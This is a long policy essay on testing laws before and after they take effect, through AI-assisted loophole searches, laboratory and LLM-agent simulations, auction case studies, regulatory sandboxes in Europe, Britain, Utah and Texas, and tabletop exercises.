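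Sadler and Sherburn (2025) ran a harder test in *Legal Zero-Days*. Lawyers spent 3 to 10 hours on each puzzle, planting a subtle flaw in a real statute, for instance by narrowing a definition so that an important duty no longer applied. Models then reviewed the altered text as if for Australia's parliamentary drafters. The best model of mid-2025 found the flaw only 10% of the time, with wide uncertainty. Current models are much stronger, so the score is mainly of historical interest, but planting flaws is a good way to measure how thorough a search is. Suppose a lawyer hides ten flaws in a copy of a bill, and reviewers find seven of them along with 14 real loopholes. If the real loopholes are as hard to find as the planted flaws, the bill contains about 20 real loopholes, and the reviewers have missed about six.

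### Lessons from tax

People have searched tax law for loopholes more than they have searched any AI law. Fratrič, Holzenberger and Restrepo Amariles (2025), in *Can AI Expose Tax Loopholes?*, translated parts of several countries' tax and company law into computer code. Their program then tried thousands of ways for a multinational to set up subsidiaries and license a patent among them. Every complete arrangement earned the same revenue in the same four countries, so a neutral tax system would have left nearly equal after-tax profits. Instead, the profits differed sharply, and the most profitable group led back to the "Double Irish with a Dutch Sandwich", a notorious scheme that routed profits through Ireland and the Netherlands toward Bermuda. The choice of countries and laws made this discovery likely. Turning law into code was the main bottleneck, because language models did it unreliably.

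The underlying check would suit AI law even without the code. A drafter can describe the same dangerous model under several arrangements, such as one company or two, one long training run or several short ones, and sale to customers or internal use. If the duties change while the danger stays the same, the drafter has probably found a loophole.

In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) gave models the legal texts themselves instead of translating them into code. They assembled 36 known American tax strategies, each of which took an expert at least nine hours to reconstruct and verify. Given only the background, the goals and the relevant law, OpenAI's o1-preview produced a fully working strategy in 11 of the 36 cases, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 did so in 7. One of o1-preview's strategies appears to have been new. It used a shared trust fund to pass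 losses to one investor and gains to others.

The models were worse at rejecting bad ideas. Blair-Stanek and colleagues sabotaged one step in each strategy so that no expert would accept it, then asked the models whether the result was at least legally arguable. Claude 4 approved 20 of the 36, and the two other leading models approved 12 and 14. Similarly, SocioHack's trained model recognized only 37% of its own discoveries as exploits when asked. Generating candidate loopholes now takes little effort, but checking them still takes expert time. The Stimson Center's *Hybrid AI and Human Red Teams* calls for pairing AI with human experts before technology policies take effect, and these results suggest that the humans should do the checking.

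### Drafting as a game

Yew and Demirchyan, in *Red Teaming the Law* (2026), frame the matching of a regulation's text to its goals as a zero-sum game, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. They describe the work as early-stage. In the simplest version of such a game, the drafter chooses a text *t*, and the firm then chooses the most harmful conduct *c* that the text still allows. If *H*(*c*) is the harm, the drafter looks for the text that makes the worst case as mild as possible:

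min over *t* of [ max over *c* allowed by *t* of *H*(*c*) ].

This formula captures the order of moves, since the firm reads the final text before it acts. But a drafter who followed it literally would prohibit almost everything, because a total ban leaves no harmful conduct to choose. To be usable, the formula must also count the burden that the text places on harmless conduct. The game is then no longer zero-sum, because the drafter and the firms both want that burden to be small. Fratrič and colleagues warn of the same problem in tax, where a restriction that blocks avoidance can also block honest arrangements, and they recommend targeting only the most serious abuses.

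### Precise rules and broad standards

A firm subject to a precise rule, such as a threshold of 10²⁶ operations, knows exactly where its duties begin and can stop just short of that point. *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates firms that learn from experience and copy one another. In the simulation, fixed rules precise enough for a computer to apply raised a measure of clustering at the legal line from 0.367 to 0.411. Routinely updating the rules was not the same as designing them to resist gaming. Because the firms are simulated, the results support the mechanism but don't estimate its size in any real industry.

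A broad standard, such as "reasonable care", gives a firm no exact line to stay just short of. But it also gives Chilson's prosecutor room to stretch the law and leaves honest firms unsure what the law requires. SB 53 would give that prosecutor less room, because it uses fixed figures for catastrophic damage and has no clause for comparable harms. As a result, an AI accident costing $900 million and injuring nobody would normally fall below the reporting threshold, and real events have already fallen below it.

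The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules cost more to write and standards cost more to apply, so rules suit conduct that happens often and standards suit rare or varied conduct. On that reasoning, a filing deadline should be a fixed number because the same deadline question arises for every report. The definition of a serious incident should be somewhat broad because future incidents may differ from past ones.

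Drafters can also back up a rule with a standard. Many countries' tax laws include a general anti-avoidance rule, which lets the authorities disregard an arrangement that has no real purpose except to save tax. Similarly, under the EU AI Act, a developer that keeps a general-purpose model just below 10²⁵ operations can still face the stricter duties if evaluations show that the model has high-impact capabilities. The developer may try to influence the evaluations, perhaps by choosing tests on which its model does poorly, but that takes more effort than stopping a training run early, and outside evaluators might notice it.

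### Does a search give evaders a map?

Publishing a list of loopholes could help firms that want to use them. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 strategies to researchers at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) but published only five, partly to keep the rest from people building tools for tax avoiders. The IRS publicly describes abusive schemes without giving enough detail to copy them. Liu and colleagues also withheld plans that might work against rules in force.

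Keeping a loophole secret protects the public only if evaders could not find it themselves, and the largest AI developers have good lawyers and the best search tools. Secrecy also removes the pressure to fix the loophole. How much to disclose depends on whether the law is in force. Nobody can exploit a draft bill, and open criticism helps legislators correct it. Once the law is in force, the red team should tell the agency and the legislature first, publish the general type of loophole, and set a date for releasing the details. Security researchers treat software flaws in much the same way.

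Another objection is that patches make a law longer without making it safer. SocioHack's 58 drug-patent patches show how this can happen, but the 2003 reform that its model rediscovered was short. Drug makers had been able to obtain several 30-month delays against the same generic competitor. Congress limited them to one, so the law didn't need to list the pretexts for additional delays.

Drafters can test a patch before adopting it by repeating the search with the same effort. A good patch lowers the gain from the best remaining loophole and leaves a set of harmless cases unaffected. If the patch only changes the wording of the winning plan, drafters should discard it and consider deleting the exemption or definition that made the plan possible.

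### Who gains more from AI search

Drafters can search first and in private, try hundreds of versions of a clause, and change the text whenever they find a problem. Firms must work with the text as written, but they can search it for years with newer models, they know their own business better than any official does, and they may need only one loophole. A tax adviser often needs only an arguable position to protect a client from penalties, so a model that labels too many schemes arguable wastes more of the drafter's time than the evader's.

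Suppose that a bill has ten loopholes and the drafter's search finds six, roughly SocioHack's rate. If a firm's search has a 60% chance of finding each of the other four, independently of the drafter's results, the firm has a 97% chance of finding at least one. The drafter would need to find about 98% of loopholes for the firm to have a 90% chance of finding none. The drafter's odds improve if both searches miss the same loopholes, as they might if they use the same model. But the drafter can't count on that, and would miss fewer loopholes by combining several models with people from different professions.

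AI search therefore favors drafters before a law passes, if they use it, and evaders afterwards. How much of the advantage drafters can regain depends on who can change the text. New York's new office could repeat the search whenever a stronger model appears and close gaps in its own regulations within months, but firms can keep searching the statute's definition of a critical safety incident for loopholes until the legislature amends it.

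## Testing incentives with laboratory games and simulations

A rule with no loophole in its wording can still reward the wrong conduct. Suppose a state published the number of incidents each AI developer reported. The most candid developer would look the most dangerous, so every developer would have a reason to define an incident as narrowly as the rule allowed. Lawyers searching the text for loopholes would probably miss this problem, because it comes from the incentives the rule creates. California avoids the problem by publishing only anonymized totals.

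Mechanism design is the branch of economics that studies how to choose rules so that self-interested players, each with private information, produce the result the rule-maker wants. The standard example is a sealed-bid auction that the economist William Vickrey analyzed in 1961, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. Bidders' own bids affect whether they win but not what they pay, so nobody gains by bidding more or less than the item is worth to them. If winners paid their own bids, everyone would have a reason to bid less than the item is worth to them. An oversight body has a similar problem to the auctioneer's, because it needs firms to reveal what only they know.

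To test a rule in a laboratory, experimenters reduce it to a game. They specify the players, their choices, what each player knows when choosing, and the payoff to each player from every combination of choices. They then pay volunteers according to their success in the game, or program software agents to play it, and look for players who gain by misreporting or colluding. If they find any, they change the rule and run the game again.

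### The sulfur dioxide auction

In 1990, Congress created a market in allowances to emit sulfur dioxide, the main cause of acid rain. Each allowance let a power company emit one ton. Existing plants received most of them free, but the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) held back about 2.8% to auction every year. Companies could offer their own allowances in the same auctions by naming a minimum price. The EPA matched the seller with the lowest minimum price to the highest remaining bidder, and the seller received the amount that bidder had bid.

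Suppose the remaining bids are $300 and $200, and an allowance is worth $150 to each of two sellers. The seller who asks for less receives $300, and the other receives $200. Each therefore has a reason to ask for less than $150, at the risk of selling at a loss if the bids turn out to be low. The EPA knew about this incentive but didn't expect it to lower asking prices systematically.

Cason (1995), in *An Experimental Investigation of the Seller Incentives in the EPA's Emission Trading Auction*, tested that expectation with a reversed version of the rule, in which buyers competed for one item. The highest bidder won if the bid was at least as high as a randomly drawn price, and paid that price. These buyers could gain by bidding too much, just as the EPA's sellers could gain by asking too little.

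Theory predicts how much too much. If every price up to some maximum is equally likely, a winner who bids *b* pays *b*/2 on average, so an item worth *v* yields a profit of *v* − *b*/2. The chance that the random price is below *b* is proportional to *b*. If there are *N* buyers, whose values are evenly spread and who all inflate their bids by the same factor, the chance of outbidding the other *N* − 1 is proportional to *b*ᴺ⁻¹. Each buyer therefore maximizes

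*b*ᴺ × (*v* − *b*/2),

and the best bid is 2*N*/(*N* + 1) times the item's value. That is 1.5 times the value with three buyers and 1.71 times with six, so more competition makes the misstatement worse.

Cason's subjects, undergraduates who earned about $20 each, mostly bid even more than the theory predicted. Groups of six inexperienced buyers captured only 38% of the possible gains from trade, compared with a predicted 81%. But when Cason replaced the subjects' human opponents with programs that bid the theoretical amount, their bids no longer differed systematically from the prediction. The subjects may therefore have bid more because they were reacting to a few aggressive rivals, an effect that a simulation using only perfectly rational software would have missed.

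In *EPA's New Emissions Trading Mechanism*, Cason and Plott (1996) ran twelve laboratory markets with both buyers and sellers. Under the EPA's rule, both sides misstated what the allowances were worth to them, which pushed prices down. In an auction with a single price for everyone, traders bid more honestly and the gains from trade were larger.

The real market turned out differently, as Joskow, Schmalensee and Bailey (1996) showed in *Auction Design and the Market for Sulfur Dioxide Emissions*. By March 1996, the EPA's auctions had sold 777,610 allowances, only 2,610 of them from private sellers. Most private sellers had asked for too much rather than too little, perhaps to show their state regulators that they couldn't have sold at a better price. Meanwhile, companies had traded about 6.7 million allowances in private deals. Once those deals established a market price, nobody had to accept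 a worse price at the auction. By 1995, auction and private prices were almost identical.

The experiments correctly identified what the rule rewarded, but the players had nowhere else to trade, so the results couldn't show how much this would matter once companies could trade elsewhere. The experiments would still have been useful before Congress acted, because a few afternoons with paid students might have settled an argument about how buyers would bid. Schmalensee, who worked on the policy in the first Bush administration, spent hours failing to persuade congressional staff that buyers would not simply bid the most they were willing to pay.

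### Bids that carried messages

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) began auctioning radio spectrum in 1994. *Laboratory Experimental Testbeds* (Plott, 1997) reports that experiments helped the agency choose rules, test its software and manage the first auctions for mobile communications. The FCC sold many licenses at once, and bidding on all of them stayed open until nobody wanted to raise any bid. After each round, everyone could see who had bid what.

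Some bidders used this openness to threaten their rivals. *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions* (Cramton and Schwartz, 1999) reconstructs a contest between two companies, US West and McLeod, in the auction of 1996–97. Both wanted the license for Rochester, Minnesota, market number 378 on the FCC's list. US West bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod had long held the highest bid. The last three digits showed McLeod that it was being punished for bidding on Rochester. McLeod had to raise its earlier bid by $58,000 to recover Waterloo. After US West did the same in another Iowa market, McLeod stopped bidding on Rochester.

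Cramton and Schwartz searched 23,157 bids and found 37 episodes of this kind. Six of the 153 bidders signaled regularly, and they won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by population covered. On two of the three frequency blocks, these six paid $2.50 per resident, while the other bidders paid $4.34. After adjusting for differences between markets, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41. Direct losses on the licenses that bidders won after a successful threat were an estimated $12 million to $18 million, a small amount in an auction that raised over $2 billion. Cramton and Schwartz suspect that the possibility of retaliation also kept prices down elsewhere. But their evidence is circumstantial, and the six may have paid less for other reasons.

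The FCC later made bidders choose from fixed increments, so they could no longer write messages in the final digits of their bids, but this did not stop retaliation. In 14 of the 37 episodes, the bidder had punished a rival without using a code, and this worked half the time, about as often as the coded threats.

Experimenters had already seen such strategic bidding "many times," according to the economists David Porter and Vernon Smith, whom Giberson quotes in *FCC Auction Design*. Banks, Olson and colleagues, in *Theory, Experiment and the Federal Communications Commission Spectrum Auctions*, blame the decision to reveal bidders' identities. The auction's designers had hoped that openness would help bidders learn what the licenses were worth, but it also helped them collude. Porter and Smith, who also worked on the second paper, are experimenters with a professional interest in recommending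 more experiments, though the coded bids support their general point. A small laboratory auction probably would not have revealed the code itself, because when there are few licenses, a rival can probably guess the reason for a punishment without a coded number. A later comparison of auction formats for the FCC used 7 bidders and 18 licenses, whereas the 1996–97 auction had 1,479 licenses.

The FCC eventually commissioned an experiment that was closer to a stress test. Cybernomics' *Plans and Procedures for the Experimental Testing of the FCC Package Bidding System* describes how 30 trained subjects could earn more by exploiting any weakness in a new auction system. The contractor also offered a bounty for software errors and promised to report any loopholes after each day's auction. An AI oversight body could similarly hire experienced compliance lawyers to play a developer, and pay them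 more the more they reduced the developer's costs.

Experiments can also help an agency decide what to tell the firms it oversees. In another experiment that Cason worked on, landholders offered to carry out environmental projects for payment. Those with the best projects exaggerated their costs more when the regulator revealed how valuable the projects were. An AI office could use the same design to test whether developers report incidents differently when they know how the office ranks the reports.

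### California's electricity market

California opened its wholesale electricity market to competition in 1998. Traders bought and sold power through a new Power Exchange, while the grid operator ran a second market to cover last-minute shortages. The operator capped the price it would pay for power from inside the state, but would pay more for power from outside in an emergency. Traders at the energy company Enron bought power in California, sent it on paper to a partner in another state, and sold it back above the cap. They also collected fees for relieving congested power lines by scheduling electricity around a loop, although this did not reduce the congestion.

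Enron's lawyers described these schemes in memos that federal regulators published in 2002. The schemes were one cause of the 2000–01 crisis, along with drought, expensive natural gas and generators that withheld power. The crisis brought rolling blackouts and bankrupted the state's largest utility.

A laboratory game would probably have exposed the first scheme quickly if it had let players trade in both markets and across the state line, because buying at a capped price and selling at an uncapped one takes little ingenuity. A test of the Power Exchange alone would have missed it, and the congestion scheme would have appeared only if the game included power lines outside the operator's control. Similarly, a game about New York's reporting rule should let developers choose to follow an equivalent federal standard, if officials have approved one, to show whether firms would use that option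 to report less.

### Language models as players

Experiments with human subjects are expensive and slow, so researchers have begun to replace the subjects with language models. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) simulated both individual crime and a dispute between a company and its workers in *Law in Silico*. To simulate crime, they created 10,000 agents with ages, incomes, educations and other traits based on national statistics. They put each agent in a tempting situation, such as a luxury shop, and offered it two lawful choices and one crime. They then compared the share of agents that chose the crime with official crime rates in four unnamed countries.

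The results depended heavily on which model played the agents. In Country A, a developed country with an official assault rate of 0.26%, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 chose assault 0.25% of the time and Meta's Llama 3.3 chose it 12% of the time. In Country C, Llama chose assault 36% of the time, although the official rate was 0.01%. Wang and colleagues suggest that developing countries under-record crime, but this cannot explain Llama's result in Country A. Even the close matches may be partly luck, because the simulation measured how many agents would attack someone in one particular bar, while the official figure counts recorded assaults per resident.

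The agents also responded too uniformly to threats. In Country A, none of Qwen's agents chose a crime once Wang and colleagues told them that serious consequences were likely. An AI office that relied on agents like these might conclude that a stern warning would end concealment.

The workplace simulation is closer to AI oversight. A company tried to maximize its profit over four simulated months while three workers tried to protect their pay, hours and safety. Another language model acted as referee, and the simulated legislature could write new laws. Each time the law closed a loophole, the company moved to another form of exploitation. On the researchers' scale, workers' welfare averaged 58.75 without any law and 67.52 with an evolving one. When courts and legislators had a 70% chance of reversing any decision that favored the workers, the workers filed about half as many lawsuits.

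These patterns are plausible, but Wang and colleagues did not check them against data from real workplaces, and they ran each setting only six times. They also instructed the company to maximize its profit, so its search for new loopholes partly reflects that instruction. A real company employs engineers, lawyers and managers who want different things and may not tell one another what they know.

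Running more agents does little to solve this, because agents built on one model share its errors. Newer models may imitate people better, but agents built on the same one will still share its errors. If any two agents' errors have a correlation of *ρ*, then *n* agents provide only as much information as *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, a thousand agents provide about as much information as two independent ones. Language models are also trained on a great deal of economics writing, so they may give the textbook answer about deterrence whether or not firms behave that way.

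Simulated agents are more useful for suggesting strategies than for predicting how many firms will adopt them. Testers can let the agents play hundreds of versions of a rule, then give the most profitable strategies to paid human players. To check the agents' predictions, testers need a rule whose effects became known only after the model behind the agents was trained. The sulfur dioxide auction would be a poor choice because its results are probably in the training data.

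### Two developers and a safe harbor

A small game shows how one developer's decision to report can depend on another's. Suppose developers A and B have each had an incident caused by the same flaw in a widely used software tool. Reporting costs $2 million in legal work and $6 million in penalties for poor controls. A developer that stays silent loses $30 million if someone exposes it and nothing otherwise. If both stay silent, each has a 20% chance of exposure. If only one reports, the office learns about the flaw and questions the other, whose chance of exposure rises to 50%.

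The table gives the expected costs in millions of dollars, with A's cost first.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 8, 8 | 8, 15 |
| A stays silent | 15, 8 | 6, 6 |

An equilibrium is a pair of choices where neither firm can do better by changing only its own. This game has two, one where both firms report and one where both stay silent, because each firm does best by copying the other. Both firms prefer the silent equilibrium, which costs them $6 million each instead of $8 million. A firm should report only if it thinks the other is more than 22% likely to report.

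A safe harbor reduces or waives the penalty for firms that report early and candidly. For example, it might cut their penalty from $6 million to $3 million.

| | B reports | B stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| A reports | 5, 5 | 5, 15 |
| A stays silent | 15, 5 | 6, 6 |

Each firm now does better by reporting, whatever the other does, so it is no longer an equilibrium for both to stay silent. The expected cost of having an incident falls only from $6 million to $5 million, which preserves most of the incentive to prevent one. Waiving the whole penalty would also make both firms report, but an incident would then cost only $2 million.

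Offering the reduction only to the first firm that reports would be riskier. If both reported at once and a coin toss decided who came first, each would pay $6.5 million on average. Reporting would still be the better choice for each firm alone, but both would be better off if they agreed to stay silent. Firms that deal with each other repeatedly might sustain such an agreement by threatening retaliation, as the spectrum bidders did. When the reduction is open to both, they gain nothing from such an agreement, because each pays less by reporting than by staying silent.

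The result also depends on the chance of exposure. If that chance were 10% instead of 20% when both firms stayed silent, silence would cost only $3 million and would still be an equilibrium under the safe harbor. The office would have to cut the penalty below $1 million to remove that equilibrium.

Experimenters could pay pairs of volunteers to play both versions, and let some pairs talk beforehand. The payoffs alone cannot determine which equilibrium people settle on without a safe harbor, but the experiment would show it. The game should also let players claim the reduced penalty with a partial report that leaves out the most damaging facts. If many players do this, the office will need a way to check that a report is candid before it reduces the penalty.

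## Using regulatory sandboxes to test the rule and the regulator

Firms in a regulatory sandbox try real products under supervision, often on real customers and sometimes with the usual rules suspended, so the stakes are higher than in a laboratory game, where players risk only the experimenters' money. The idea came from Mark Walport, then the British government's chief scientific adviser, who modeled it on clinical trials (Ahern, 2025, *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*). The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, opened the first one in 2016, and dozens of countries copied it. But most sandboxes test the product without testing the regulator, just as a clinical trial doesn't test the agency that will approve the drug.

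### From application to exit

Firms apply to join a sandbox, and the agency chooses which to admit. Under Article 58 of the EU AI Act, each firm and the national authority agree on a sandbox plan that sets the objectives, conditions, timetable and methods. The firm then develops and tests its system while officials watch and advise it on the law. At the end, the authority writes an exit report on the results, which the firm can later use as evidence in audits, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025), a paper on technical assessment under the Act.

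European firms get little else in return. A firm that follows the plan in good faith is safe from administrative fines but remains liable for any harm it causes, as the legal blog Verfassungsblog (2026) points out. The authority can't relax the Act's requirements for participants, and Ahern adds that finishing the program creates no presumption that the product complies.

A sandbox can test the product, the rule or the regulator, and each test needs different evidence.

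| Under test | Question | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Is the system safe enough to sell? | Errors, complaints and harm to users |
| Rule | Can firms tell what the law requires, and does obeying it reduce the danger? | Clauses that firms read differently, or obeyed without making the product safer |
| Regulator | Do officials notice problems and respond in time? | A list of problems that actually occurred, to compare with those the officials found |

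A medical chatbot that gives sound advice for a year passes the product test, but its supervisors have had nothing to catch.

### Europe's slow start

Article 57 of the AI Act requires every member state to have at least one national AI sandbox. The Digital Omnibus, the 2026 law that amended the Act, moved the deadline from August 2, 2026 to August 2, 2027, as *MARLA* (2026), a paper on how regulators learn from the Act, explains. In August 2025, a year before the original deadline, only Spain had a sandbox running and sixteen states had announced no plans for one, according to a count by the European Parliament's researchers cited in Shaping Tomorrow's *The Empty Sandbox* (2026).

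The Act lists "evidence-based regulatory learning" among the aims of a sandbox, so testing the rule is an official purpose, but it doesn't require authorities to test their own supervision. Differences between national authorities could make this omission serious. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026) warns that some authorities may have far fewer resources than others, and that firms might seek out the least strict sandbox. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reports that the member states agreed on common principles for sandboxes of every kind on December 4, 2026. The agreement is a recommendation and also asks governments to keep the burden on firms low.

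Spain opened its pilot in April 2025 and closed it in June 2026. The pilot received 44 applications, and 11 AI systems completed it, according to Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation's *Government successfully concludes Europe’s first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026). Participants first received training on the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, then analyzed and adapted their products, and finally had them checked for compliance. Spain's AI supervision agency, AESIA (2025), used this work to produce 16 documents: two introductory guides, thirteen on technical requirements such as risk management and data governance, and a checklist.

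The guides are useful to firms that never took part, and writing them must have forced officials to decide what vague clauses meant. But guidance on how to comply with a rule isn't evidence that the rule works. The program also checked firms it had trained and advised, so it was partly assessing its own advice. The ministry awarded diplomas to mark the results, but its announcement lists no requirement that proved unworkable and no problem that the supervisors missed.

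### Britain, Utah and Texas

The UK's medicines regulator, the MHRA, runs a sandbox for medical AI called the AI Airlock. Its second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026, according to GMJ News' *UK medicines regulator completes second phase of AI sandbox* (2026). In November 2026, the MHRA announced another for mental health products in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation*. This sandbox is meant to explore how officials can evaluate and regulate the products' safety measures, so it comes closer to testing the rule. The government also wants an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox covering the whole economy. It remains a proposal because it needs an act of Parliament, according to a speaker in a House of Lords debate that Westminster Brief recorded in March 2026.

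Utah has gone further in letting AI do regulated work. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can temporarily waive state rules for a company while officials study what rules the state might need (Banta, *Utah is studying AI in the wild today*, 2026). In January 2026, the state signed an agreement with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) sets out three phases of review by doctors. In the first, a doctor approves every renewal before it reaches the pharmacy. In the second, a doctor reviews every renewal soon afterward. In the third, doctors check only a random sample. The system may not prescribe new drugs, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

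The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which advises the state on medical practice, learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April, it called on the state to suspend the program immediately, arguing that every refill requires clinical judgment. The state refused, saying that doctors were still reviewing every renewal and that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch.

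After about three months, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy published a status report in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. Where doctors had disagreed with the system, Doctronic itself rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate". An outside red team had found possible vulnerabilities, though the office judged that the safeguards would protect typical users. These findings are evidence about the product, but the office did not describe checking Doctronic's figures against patients' records, so readers can't tell whether it would have noticed a missing case.

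In October 2026, Utah approved three more health AI pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state is bringing in outside evaluators this time. If they evaluate only the AI systems, the state's supervision will remain untested.

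Texas law offers the broadest relief. Under the Texas Legislature's *Business and Commerce Code*, an approved company can test an AI system for up to 36 months without a license it would normally need. Neither the attorney general nor a state agency may punish it for breaking a waived rule during the test. The company must report every quarter on how the system performs and handles risks, and on feedback from users. The Department of Information Resources, which runs the program, must tell the legislature each year how many companies took part, how the systems performed and which laws should change. It does not have to report how well it supervised the companies. In August 2026, the state had still not appointed the council that the department must consult in creating the program, according to GovTech's *DIR Begins AI Sandbox Work With Six State Agencies*. The six agencies belong to a separate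 sandbox for the government's own AI systems.

### Trying to comply with a draft

A government can test a rule with firms before it takes effect. In policy prototyping, organizers ask firms to apply selected clauses of a draft rule to their own products as if the clauses were law. The firms record what they did, what it cost and where they couldn't tell what the text required. The organizers then look for clauses that several firms found unclear or interpreted in incompatible ways.

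The best-known case is Open Loop, a program that Meta created and funded. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (Deckenbrunnen, Buscemi and colleagues, 2026) recounts how more than fifty companies took part in its trials of the draft AI Act and identified requirements that they found unclear. Some clauses in the draft would have been hard for any firm to follow. One required the data used to train high-risk systems to be "free of errors and complete", which almost no large dataset is. The final Act requires this only "to the best extent possible". An engineer trying to comply with the original wording would have quickly found this problem, which a lawyer who only read the draft might have missed.

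Meta had an interest in the outcome, since it develops AI models and the Act would regulate it. The companies' difficulties may well have been real, but this interest affects which ones they were likely to mention. A firm has good reason to complain that a duty is vague or expensive, but not to reveal that it is easy to evade. Prototyping therefore tends to find rules that are too strict or confusing and miss those that are too weak. A public body could reduce the bias by paying for the trial itself and asking some participants to satisfy the draft as cheaply as possible without making their product any safer.

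Organizers also have to decide which unclear clauses need fixing. Deckenbrunnen and colleagues argue that some legal uncertainty is unavoidable and even useful, because regulators and firms work out what a broad requirement means by applying it. Settling every detail early would end that process too soon. On this view, organizers should use a prototype to separate clauses that firms can clarify through practice from those that let two firms do opposite things and both claim to comply.

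### Measuring investment instead of protection

In 2017 the FCA published the first assessment of a regulatory sandbox, which was its own. Of the firms that finished testing in the first round, 90% were moving toward a wider launch, and 40% of participants had raised money during or after their tests (CMS Law-Now's *FCA regulatory sandbox lessons learned from the first year in operation*). The FCA also reported success in protecting consumers. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a review of the first decade, Allen (2025) points out that the FCA based this conclusion partly on having designed safeguards for each test, which doesn't show that the safeguards protected anyone.

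Independent economists have mostly studied the firms' finances. *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding* (Cornelli et al., 2020) compared British financial technology firms that entered the sandbox at different times with similar firms that stayed out. Entry increased the capital firms raised by about 15% and their chance of raising any by 50%. Participants also survived longer and obtained more patents. Smaller and younger firms gained the most. Firms whose chief executive had a background in financial law gained less, which suggests the regulator's advice was part of the benefit.

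Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, reached a different conclusion about participants. They matched each firm in the sandbox with one outside it that had started in the same industry and year. Participants did better than their matches, but no better after the sandbox than before it, so the FCA may simply have attracted or picked stronger firms. Hellmann and colleagues did find that when one firm entered the sandbox, more start-ups formed and raised money in the same industry.

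Even if economists settled this disagreement, they would learn little about whether sandboxes protect customers. Cornelli and colleagues acknowledge that investors may treat admission to a sandbox as a stamp of approval. A firm could therefore raise more money without its customers being any safer. To measure protection, researchers would need to compare later complaints, losses and violations at similar firms inside and outside the sandbox. They would also need data on many customers, because if a product seriously harms one customer in 2,000, a test on 1,000 customers has a 61% chance of producing no such harm.

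### Willing firms and attentive officials

Firms that volunteer for a sandbox are probably more cooperative than those that stay away, especially in Europe, where they accept close scrutiny in return for little benefit. Suppose officials find 90% of the problems at candid firms but only 30% at evasive ones. In a sandbox with only candid firms, officials would appear to catch 90% of problems. If evasive firms caused half of the problems in the market, officials would catch only 60% across the market.

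Participants also receive far more attention than an ordinary firm will. If ten officials supervise 12 firms in a sandbox and later supervise 300, each firm will get one twenty-fifth as much of their time. Ahern notes that sandboxes are expensive to run and help only the few firms admitted. An agency that wants to know how it will perform after launch should limit the hours it spends on each participant to what it could give every firm in the market, except in emergencies.

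A subtler danger is that the regulator becomes a promoter. Officials who have selected a firm and worked with it for a year may want it to succeed, and Allen argues that these conditions favour regulatory capture. Governments often make this worse by giving a sandbox two purposes. A British minister said in June 2026 that the AI Growth Lab would "unlock cross-economy growth" as well as provide evidence for reform (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Utah's Department of Commerce says that it promotes no company and has no stake in the outcome. Yet the state's page introducing the Doctronic pilot calls prescription renewals "safe, routine requests", a claim the medical board disputed and the pilot was supposed to test.

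### A sandbox that could embarrass its owner

An agency can adapt a sandbox to test itself. Suppose New York's new AI office wants to test a draft regulation on incident reports. A dozen companies agree to use AI agents for six months and report incidents under the draft. Before any company applies, the office writes down its questions and a pass mark for each, and files them with an outside auditor. It might ask what share of reportable events its staff understood within five days, how often they demanded an explanation for something harmless, and how many hours each company spent complying with the draft.

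One participating company has the job of exploiting the rule. Experienced compliance lawyers and engineers run its agents, using simulated customers so that their tactics can't hurt anyone. They try to tell the office as little as the rule's wording allows. They record every event and tactic in a dated log that goes to the auditor, and they earn more for each event the office fails to discover. All participants agree in advance to include such a company, and the office's staff know there is one but not which it is.

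The log is a list of what really happened, which ordinary sandboxes lack. If it contains 20 reportable events and the staff found 14, the miss rate is 30%. With so few events, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%, and the range would be wider if the company used the same trick repeatedly. Testing with two or three such companies that use different tactics would give a better estimate.

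Meanwhile, a second team from another agency repeats the supervision of several companies using the same files, without seeing the first team's conclusions. If the teams disagree, either the draft is unclear or one of them has made a mistake. If both miss an event in the log, the office probably needs new powers to obtain information rather than new staff.

Before the sandbox opens, the office should commit to publishing the results, including its own failures. Confidentiality is a weak reason to refuse. Under the AI Act, an exit report becomes public only if both the firm and the authority agree, and Texas must protect participants' trade secrets, but an agency can still disclose that it missed six of 20 events without naming a company or describing a product.

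## Running tabletop and field exercises

In an exercise, the organizers simulate a serious incident for officials and firms to respond to, whereas a sandbox may run for six months without one. In a tabletop exercise, the participants sit together and talk through what they would do. In a functional exercise, they carry out their response from their own desks, with the same phones, forms and colleagues they would have in a real crisis.

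### Building an exercise

Organizers start with a claim the exercise could refute, such as "a report filed on a weekend reaches a named official the same day". They can also use the claim to decide what to simulate.

The players should be the people who would do the work. If a department head sits in for the junior official who normally opens the reports, the exercise tests the wrong person.

A control group, sometimes called the white cell, runs the exercise. The controllers play everyone who isn't there, such as the victim of an attack or a journalist. They work from a timetable that lists each new piece of information, who sends it, through which channel, and what a competent player would do next. They release facts gradually because people in a crisis often settle on an explanation early, and observers need to see whether players abandon it when the evidence changes. Controllers label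 every message as part of an exercise and stop play if a real emergency occurs.

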